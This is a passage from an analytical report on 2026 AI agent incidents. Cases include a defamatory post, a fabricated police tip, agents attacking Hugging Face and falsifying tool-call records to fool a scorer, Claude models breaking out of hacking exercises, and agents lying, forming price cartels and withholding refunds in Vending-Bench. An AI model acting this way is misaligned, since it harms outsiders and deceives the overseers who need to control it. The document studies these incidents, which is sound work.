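It is hard to say how much harm the post did. It publicly attacked a volunteer's reputation, and people caused some of the trouble that followed. Shambaugh's follow-up to his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to him that he had never written. He suspects that the reporters asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that the chatbot made them up. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. One was a warning that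 false content can become part of "a persistent public record".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's post on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents with considerable freedom. It ran inside a sandboxed virtual machine (a computer simulated within another computer) and had its own accounts so that the operator's personal data could not leak.

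This sandbox protected the operator but not Shambaugh, because the agent also had working accounts on the open web. An agent running in a sandbox may therefore still be able to attack strangers. The Vending-Bench sandbox protected both the operator and outsiders.

The attack is well documented because it happened in public, but its cause is much less clear. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which also makes it hard to tell which model did what. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. The operator is also anonymous and has an obvious motive to play down their own part. If the standing instructions told the agent to be combative, or to hit back when someone refused its code, the post was closer to obedience than to escalation.

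It is also doubtful that the agent had broken down. Unlike Sonnet and Haiku in their vending runs, the matplotlib agent seems to have understood events correctly. A maintainer had rejected its code because an AI had written it. The agent assumed the maintainer had bad motives and then carried out a coherent plan. That is worse for the person accused than a breakdown, because readers are more likely to believe a coherent accusation than an incoherent one.

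### The gym waiting list

In another case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list. The harm was small, but the stranger had never agreed to deal with an agent, and nothing blocked the removal.

The act alone does not show what triggered it. An agent might remove a competitor to get its user into a full class, which would be ruthless but not confused. It might also misread the list and remove the wrong person while trying to cancel its own user's entry. Telling these explanations apart would require a log of what the agent had read and written beforehand. Even if the agent acted deliberately, the case would resemble the FBI email only if the agent had first mistaken an ordinary obstacle, such as a full class, for something much worse.

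### The false tip in Philadelphia

In 2025, O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* described AI models that tried to contact the police when asked to do something possibly illegal. As far as its writer could tell, this had happened only in research. A year later, a model messaged a real police department, though it wasn't reporting any wrongdoing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several episodes, including one involving Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's cheaper models. The agent's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved killing and belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips from the public. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the agent filled in the page's tip form and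 submitted it, though no user wanted a tip sent.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the agent wrote in its tip that it might have information about the case. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named a street and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

The agent made all of this up. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect, so no one could have matched a description. The agent took the street from the page and invented a sighting there. It left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have contacted the supposed witness.

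The agent's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not ban submitting forms in general. A false lead can damage a murder investigation, but a model might take "destructive" to mean only actions such as deleting files or cancelling orders. On that reading, the agent could have lied to the police in a polite, three-sentence tip without breaking any of its rules. It may even have left the contact fields blank because of the ban on personal data.

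A spam filter stopped the tip. The police department found it in its records marked as spam, and it had never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it. Officials did not explain why it was classed as spam, so it's unclear whether the filter would catch the next one. A filter that stopped only one such tip in 20 could still have stopped this one, so a single success doesn't show that the filter is reliable.

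A person might have stopped it too. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the department's process requires human review of every tip. But Andon's reviewer, who rejected the agent's email to MIT, knew that an agent had written it. A police officer would have had a harder job, because the tip was a short, vague message from someone who preferred not to give a name, and many true tips probably look like that.

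Nobody has reported any harm from the tip. The department found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Had the tip got through, detectives could have spent time looking for a witness and a suspect who did not exist, and the victim's family might have heard of a new lead. The police objected that the AI system had presented fabricated information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". They also complained that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what its agent had done.

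Of the cases here, this one has the strongest documentation of the act. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic found it in its own transcripts and the police then found the matching entry in their tip records. Their accounts agree, although Anthropic wanted to show that the effects were minor and the police wanted stronger safeguards.

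The explanation is less certain. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic reviewed the transcript and said Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though its view may change with further analysis. The details fit this interpretation fairly well. Someone filling in a form as a demonstration writes what a typical user might write, and a typical tip mentions a description and a place. Someone trying to mislead detectives would probably have written a more effective lie. The agent apparently made the mistake of treating a live police form as practice material, but its purpose would have made no difference to a detective who followed the lead.

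The Philadelphia agent typed its false tip into a form that any member of the public can use. Some public descriptions of Anthropic's report make this sound like unauthorised access. The White House spoke of "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Engadget's headline was *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Both were describing several incidents together, and in some of them agents did get round access controls.

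### Other forms on live websites

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence does not explain the tip well, because nothing had blocked the agent and it completed the task it had set itself. Persistence better explains some of the other form submissions.

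In one test, Anthropic gave a research model that it had not released a copy of a government form to practise on. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese account of the report, describes the model moving to the actual application site when the copy would not open. In a different test, Haiku 4.5 was told to complete forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several anyway because it incorrectly predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

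Citing Bloomberg, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department considered none of them. As in Philadelphia, the recipient limited the consequences, and no barrier at Anthropic stopped the forms from going out.

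These failures started much as the Vending-Bench ones did, with a page that didn't load or a mistaken belief about what came next, but they did not escalate. The agents carried on with the task and did something ordinary in the wrong place, rather than deciding that the broken page was a crime or that their mission had collapsed. A small misreading can therefore have real effects without escalation, although the effects here were slight.

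The tests in these same cases ran on the live internet, not in a sandbox. This weakens the case for calling the agents' behaviour harmless because it happened in a test, since that would require the agents to have been in a sandbox. According to Anthropic, as reported by Search Engine Journal, the public web-search tests that developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

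### What a calm agent does to the two readings

Someone who thinks the breakdowns are harmless can fairly point out that the Philadelphia agent did not have a breakdown, so its tip is not an example of comic escalation spreading from simulations to the real world. The agent had no grievance and made no threat. A filter caught its message, and no investigator lost any time.

The case does weaken three of the four grounds for being relaxed about what agents do, because the text was not absurd, the website was real, and a short message sent late in the evening was inconspicuous. It doesn't weaken the fourth, the hope that better models will do better, because Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model. However, the same report also includes models much stronger than Haiku.

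The Philadelphia tip partly supports those who see the episodes as a warning. They predicted that an agent with a working channel to the police would send a false statement through it, and this one did. But they also treat a breakdown as the danger sign, and this agent didn't have one, so an operator who watched only for threats and capital letters would have let the tip through.

The formula for harm in the previous section covered only breakdowns. The full probability has another term:

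P(harm) = P(harm after a breakdown) + P(harm without a breakdown)

The tip belongs to the second term, so it is not evidence of how often agents break down or how often a breakdown leads to an attempted escalation. But the later steps, from the tool to the harm, are much the same in both cases. Any agent that could submit that form, broken down or not, would have faced the same filter and human reviewer. A broken-down agent might have had less success getting past them, since a complaint written as a federal crime log about $24 is easier to dismiss than a plausible sighting near a named street.

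We don't know whether quiet errors or occasional breakdowns cause more harm in total. Agents spend most of their time on routine work, so even a very low rate of quiet errors could cause more. According to ITmedia, Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to detect rare abnormal behaviour. The false tip may be one of those rare cases, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many webpages the agent visited and how many forms it submitted.

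### Which cases resemble a breakdown

The known cases are a skewed sample. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, has catalogued 24 incidents from public sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* states that most of them probably occurred in real use. Twenty-one of the 24 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and the other three come from a single OpenAI blog post. The catalogue therefore depends heavily on what two companies look for and choose to disclose. Lemkin and Shambaugh added to the public record because they noticed what an agent had done to them and wrote about it. But someone who receives a plausible letter from a confused agent may never learn that an agent sent it.

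Within this sample, the matplotlib attack most resembles an escalation driven by a breakdown. The agent interpreted a small setback as hostile and responded with a disproportionate act against a person, which took effect in public. But there is no evidence that the agent had lost track of its situation. Haiku's early letters to its supplier were also coherent, even though they rested on a mistake, but the public facts about matplotlib show no such mistake, and the operator's instructions may have caused the attack.

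The available evidence doesn't show whether the Replit deletion and the gym removal were breakdowns or ordinary mistakes. Replit's agent described its own behavior in a way that almost perfectly matches a breakdown. If its log also contained signs of growing confusion before the command, it would match a breakdown more closely than the matplotlib case does. But the agent's account alone is weak evidence, and an ordinary mistake would also explain the deletion. In the gym case, the agent gave no such account.

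The Philadelphia tip and the other form submissions were not breakdowns. The agents misjudged which actions were real or permitted, but they kept working on their tasks and did not escalate a setback into a conflict.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of an agent breaking down and then escalating through a working tool. The broader claim that escalation of any kind happens only in sandboxes is harder to defend, because the matplotlib attack is a counterexample unless the operator asked for the attack.

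## Whether the 2026 break-ins by AI agents are the same kind of event

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, and no sandbox contained these acts. The break-ins were much graver than the vending-machine breakdowns, but they support reading the breakdowns as a warning only if both have the same cause. If the agents broke in while working competently, the break-ins are not evidence that breakdowns lead to serious harm.

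### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives the agent one security flaw, and the agent must use it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

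Some of the ExploitGym exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve because the flaw did not let anyone in. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The attackers obtained working credentials, private database records and private repositories.

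Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated scorer. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that this scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Early accounts gave a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they hardly needed the solutions. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so an agent could have submitted the flag it already had and received full marks.

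The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and their reasoning shows they recognised it as unethical. They joined because they thought research into cheating would be useful to everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already active there took part. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out.

The findings about motive rely on the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators had to have AI agents read much of it, though they describe these readers as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. But the main finding makes OpenAI's agents look stranger than the early accounts did, which would be surprising if the company had shaped the report to improve its image. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident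 "still the most severe event we've seen", according to WBJB's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

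| Model | How it left the exercise | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public site | 15 outside systems that installed it, and one security firm's live database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it went looking for it | The system of an unrelated company | It recognised a real company and stopped |
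| Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed to find the flag and searched more widely | User records at a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident and could not quit | An outsider's machine and one person's private information | It used up its budget |

The break-ins did limited harm. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package belonged to security firms, which install new packages to inspect them. Opus 4.7 did more direct damage by deleting a user's account while looking for a flag that was not there.

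### From a faulty test to faulty reasoning

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly said that the internet it was using was a simulation, and Anthropic took this as an explanation. On that account, the models thought they were in an exercise, but someone had given them access to the real internet.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Relying on the Replit agent's report that it had "panicked" raises the same problem. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve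 the task even when this could hurt someone.

The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the real internet, but rarely did so during the task.

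Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. In replays starting just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, adding signs of a real network raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only a direct statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and it still looked for a simulated version of the site in 22% of those replays.

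Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's system and the name matched. More proof that the company existed made no difference. A notice on the system saying that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Carelessness about permission is a less worrying fault than explaining away evidence that the company was real, but the model still changed a real company's records.

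Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the partner had cut the exercises off from the internet as planned, but it no longer thinks the mistake excuses the models.

### What the 82% figure measures

The assessment's 82% figure does not mean that Mythos 5 breaks into something in 82% of its tasks.

Anthropic built a simulated copy of the hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Another AI system generated the environment's responses and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 123 of 150 runs (82%).

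With that many runs, chance has little effect on the figure. The method that gave a range of 0.5% to 72% for one FBI report in five runs gives roughly 75% to 88% here. But the figure estimates only how often the model does something severely harmful when it has an impossible task, an auditor tempting it and no safeguards. If one real task in 10,000 put the model in that position, the rate over all tasks would be about 0.008%. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions occur in real use.

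The test environment was simulated, and in 76% of the harmful runs Mythos 5 treated everything in it as simulated. In the other 24%, it took the infrastructure to be real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never stated that both were real and then did serious harm. A sceptic can therefore say that the test measured how it behaves in a game. But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a game when it was attacking real systems, so its statements that a setting is simulated offer outsiders little protection.

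### The case for kinship

The break-ins and the breakdowns both began with a blocked task. Sonnet's storeroom was empty when it expected goods, and many of the agents at OpenAI had exercises that nobody could solve. The responses were then out of all proportion. One agent reported a machine's daily fee to the FBI, and hundreds of agents attacked a company to study a scorer that apparently did not exist. In both cases, the agents also showed very little regard for outsiders. Haiku was ready to ruin a supplier over $272.50, and Opus 4.7 treated real customers as possible hiding places for a flag.

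A closer parallel is how a false belief hardens. After Sonnet had declared its business closed, it took each new charge for another theft. Anthropic measured something similar in Mythos 5. When Anthropic paused the run soon after the model had chosen its plan and asked whether real systems might be harmed, the model said they might be in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it said so in almost none.

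Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect". In replays, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next turn, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Andon Labs described a similar pattern in its vending agents, whose language grew wilder as they read their own output.

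The internal research model wrote much like one of Andon's agents, the chief executive in the nuclear payment crisis. After its target vanished, the research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. At one point its reasoning includes three skull emojis and a passage in capitals about a sealed replica of the world with a false date. The chief executive only created notes, but the research model convinced itself of the replica theory and then attacked a real company.

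Both the early Opus 4.6 and Sonnet tried to stop but could not. The early Opus 4.6 realised that it had broken its own target and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test program made the command fail. It tried seven more times, and it started looking beyond the exercise only after the first attempt failed. Sonnet tried to close a business in a simulation that had no way to close one, and an automatic message kept telling it to continue. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for giving up and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

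The pattern also appears outside hacking exercises. OpenAI's agents misbehaved on US government websites while answering ordinary research questions. According to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* (2026), the research lab Transluce found that when the usual methods failed, some agents tried other ways to get the information, including probing for security weaknesses. One appears to have attempted a crude attack on a Department of Education site. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems.

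### The case against it

The obvious reply is that the agents behind the break-ins were good at their tasks. Mythos 5 kept to its plan through the more than 1,300 actions it needed to publish its package. The agents on OpenAI's message board divided up the work, appointed coordinators and developed words for claiming a job or telling others to stop. They sometimes got excited (one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the board), but this did not disrupt their work. In the nuclear payment crisis, by contrast, the agent's main failure was that it stopped doing anything useful.

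I would put more weight on whether the agents persisted too little or too much than on how competent they were. Sonnet gave up a business that it could have saved by checking the storeroom a few hours later, while the agents at OpenAI kept trying to finish tasks that nobody could complete. A change in training that corrects the first failure might well make the second worse.

A competing explanation for the agents' excessive persistence is their training. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers reward models for trying very aggressively to solve problems or, more precisely, to convince people that they have solved them. A model trained this way will cheat when a task is too hard, and METR found that agents routinely did so on its hardest tests.

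An experiment by Anthropic supports this. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to be more likely to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Nobody has shown that the same training causes breakdowns like that of the vending agent that wrote to the FBI.

The claim that the break-in agents stayed on task needs qualifying, because some of them did in a sense abandon their assignments. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. But these agents acted for a shared aim and knew what they were likely to lose, so their behavior was very different from declaring that a business has ceased to exist under the laws of physics.

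Some agents also tried to hide what they did, whereas breakdowns are conspicuous and nothing in the vending runs resembles this concealment. In about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, an agent had falsified the record of some tool calls to fool the scorer, mostly in small trials. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. According to Anadolu, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Mythos model in a separate test used fake accounts that imitated real people and then tried to hide its tracks.

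On balance, the attack on Hugging Face and the Mythos 5 incident look like a different class of event from the breakdowns. The incidents with the research model and the early Opus 4.6 are harder to place, because each began with an agent stuck in a task that no longer made sense. The two classes plausibly share the way a mistaken belief survives contrary evidence in a long run. This similarity makes a vending breakdown informative about more powerful agents, but it does not make the breakdown a precursor of the Hugging Face attack in the nuclear engineers' sense.

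### What evidence would separate them

Several experiments could change this judgement, and most of them need only the methods that Anthropic has already used.

Someone could give the Vending-Bench agent a tool that really closes the business. If the threats and police reports then disappeared, as the research model's attack did when it had a way out in the replays, being trapped would be a cause of both the breakdown and the attack. If the agent closed the business but kept accusing people, the breakdown would have another cause.

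Another useful test would be to show a fresh copy of Sonnet the $2 charge without the preceding history. If the copy recognised an ordinary fee, that would suggest the original had lost its judgement along the way, as Mythos 5 apparently did. If it also saw a crime, that would suggest Sonnet can't recognise such a fee even without the history.

The most decisive test would measure the effect of training by having the version of Opus 4.8 that learned to cheat and an ordinary Opus 4.8 each run a simulated vending machine for a year. If the version that learned to cheat broke down no more often, the habit behind its simulated attacks would not be what drives breakdowns. If it broke down much more often, there would be a much stronger case that the break-ins and the breakdowns are the same kind of event.

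OpenAI holds the necessary evidence for the Hugging Face incident. METR wants investigators to establish whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Both questions fell outside the scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed for the August report. The Decoder reports that METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

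### Rogue AI, hype and loss of control

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts that these agents pursue their goals in ways their operators did not intend, but he objects to calling every such case "rogue AI". He told Anadolu that the science-fiction scenario, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable until people can no longer control it, has not happened. He also distrusts the source of the stories, because companies like OpenAI have an interest in making their systems sound powerful, which attracts investment and may lead to regulation that puts the big companies at its centre.

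Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, replies that the publicity theory has become harder to defend as other testers report similar behaviour. "It went from, oh, that's interesting, to it's happening everywhere," he told Anadolu. He compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. His favourite example is the Australian gym case, in which, by Anadolu's account, the agent hacked a Pilates studio's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. He thinks agents misread the context and act on that misreading, without meaning any harm.

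Schneier has the stronger argument about hype. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, which would be unusual for planned publicity. "Everywhere" is too strong, though, because many of the serious cases come from hacking tests in which developers had switched off the safeguards and told the models to break into something. Thickstun's caution about the label holds up well, since Mythos 5 mostly stopped once it read a plain statement that the target was real.

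Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, speaks of loss of control, for reasons he gave in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued there that a machine with a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, and will have a reason to get around anyone who might switch it off. The break-ins closely fit the first half of this argument but give less support to the second, because the agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool a scorer, and the research model responded favorably to a chance to stop.

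In his written statement to a US Senate subcommittee for its 30 September hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). His main argument, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, was that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they act so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

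Neither Painter's argument nor the legal one depends on whether the break-ins were breakdowns. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, though it accepts that the breach was serious. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. Such an order would apply whether the agent was confused or competent.

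## Whether better models stop breaking down

The models behind the 2026 break-ins were much more capable than the ones that broke down over a vending machine, so greater capability does not prevent serious misconduct. It could still prevent breakdowns like the FBI email, which is what people expect from better models.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released a harder version of its test, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now has to run the business for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt first. According to Andon Labs' page on the test, a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, while the original runs stopped at 2,000. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries may come late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance on the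 last day.

Other changes to the test make a breakdown less likely for any model. Andon Labs told the agents more exactly how it would score them and gave them better tools for notes and reminders. In the original test, Sonnet had mistaken ten days without sales for the failure condition, and a reminder to check the storeroom again in the evening might have prevented several agents' first error. So if agents break down less in the new test, better models are only part of the reason.

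On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428, at about an eighth of Astra's cost per run. Models still have plenty of room to improve. According to Epoch AI, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000.

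Andon Labs says that the best models no longer struggle with coherence, and that the leaders keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The leaderboard shows money rather than breakdowns, but its error margins allow a rough check for failed runs. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the standard error of its average would be at least a quarter of that average, or about $3,900 for Astra. Andon gives Astra's margin as $1,074. The other nine models in the top ten pass the same check, so none of them seems to have had a run like Sonnet's worst one, in which it sold nothing. The check would miss an agent that made its money early in the year and broke down later.

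Newer models can be less coherent than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares its failures to those of "much worse models". It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its vending machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

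Andon suspects that too much reasoning hurt Opus 4.8's performance. When an agent's history gets too long for the model to read, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which loses details. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at the "Max" setting as at "High", which led to more than twice as many summaries. It did much better at "High", though still not as well as Opus 4.7. An operator who chooses a higher reasoning setting to get better results could therefore make an agent lose track of its business.

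### How Claude Opus 4.6 won

Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record in February 2026 with $8,017.59, nearly 50% more than the previous best. Its instructions were to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs called the model "highly motivated to win" and said it took "concerning actions" more often than earlier models, Inc. reported.

It promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, but kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It listed "refund avoidance" among its successes when it reviewed its year. It also told a supplier that it bought only from him while ordering from his competitors, and Claude World says this got it a 40% discount.

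The model went further in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location. It formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short of them.

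Opus 4.6 kept track of who its rivals were, what it owed its customers and what it had told its suppliers. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, said that earlier models were often in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and that current ones have a fairly good grasp of their situation. On this evidence, the optimists are right that better models are less confused.

The test's instructions may encourage lying, but they don't force a model to lie, and a model can win without doing so. An agent that is told to do "whatever it takes" and knows that its customers are simulated may reasonably conclude that it is playing a game in which bluffing is allowed. But GPT-6 Astra took the same test and, according to Andon, never lied.

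Later results don't show a simple trend either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier quotes, broke 11 truces and paid its customers a total of $8.54 over six arena games.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
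| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers, rivals and customers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices less often, no deception found |

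Lying and collusion returned in Claude Fable 5, which came out shortly after Opus 4.8. In extra business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With so few runs, the difference could be luck. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten.

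### Whether this is the old risk

Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 met this standard on day 200 of one run, when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

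Haiku's demand for $30,926.50 came from a false belief that checking the storeroom could have corrected. Opus 5.5 lied about prices even though it had the correct ones, so more information would not have stopped it. The two failures need different remedies, which is the best reason to treat them as separate risks.

As models improve, confused agents become less confused, but dishonest agents get better at deceiving people. Nobody would pay Haiku's bill, but a supplier did accept Opus 5.5's fake quote. Better models therefore reduce the probability of harm following a breakdown, but may increase the probability of harm without one. Agents built on better models could stop writing to the FBI and still do more damage.

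The two risks overlap in one respect, because a model can talk itself into misconduct, somewhat as Sonnet convinced itself that it was a victim of crime. Fable 5 first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". This resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. But Fable 5 understood the business correctly throughout, so it misjudged what was acceptable rather than breaking down.

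Andon could easily test how much of the lying comes from the instructions by replacing "whatever it takes" with a sentence asking the agent to obey the law and deal honestly, then running the same models again. If Opus 5.5 stopped inventing quotes, operators could largely fix the problem themselves by rewording their instructions. If it continued, they would have to check the agent's letters to suppliers for false claims.

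### Project Vend's second phase

Real shops give better evidence of whether models have improved, because their customers and suppliers are real people. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on the second phase of Project Vend, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business grew to operate in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

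Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, whose job was to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled the refunds and doubled the store credit. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

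Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents, left alone overnight, had been chatting for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Claudius replied that this was the absolute pinnacle of achievement and announced a final confirmation of its own. In a footnote, Anthropic compares these exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", its name for a similar pattern described in the Claude 4 system card.

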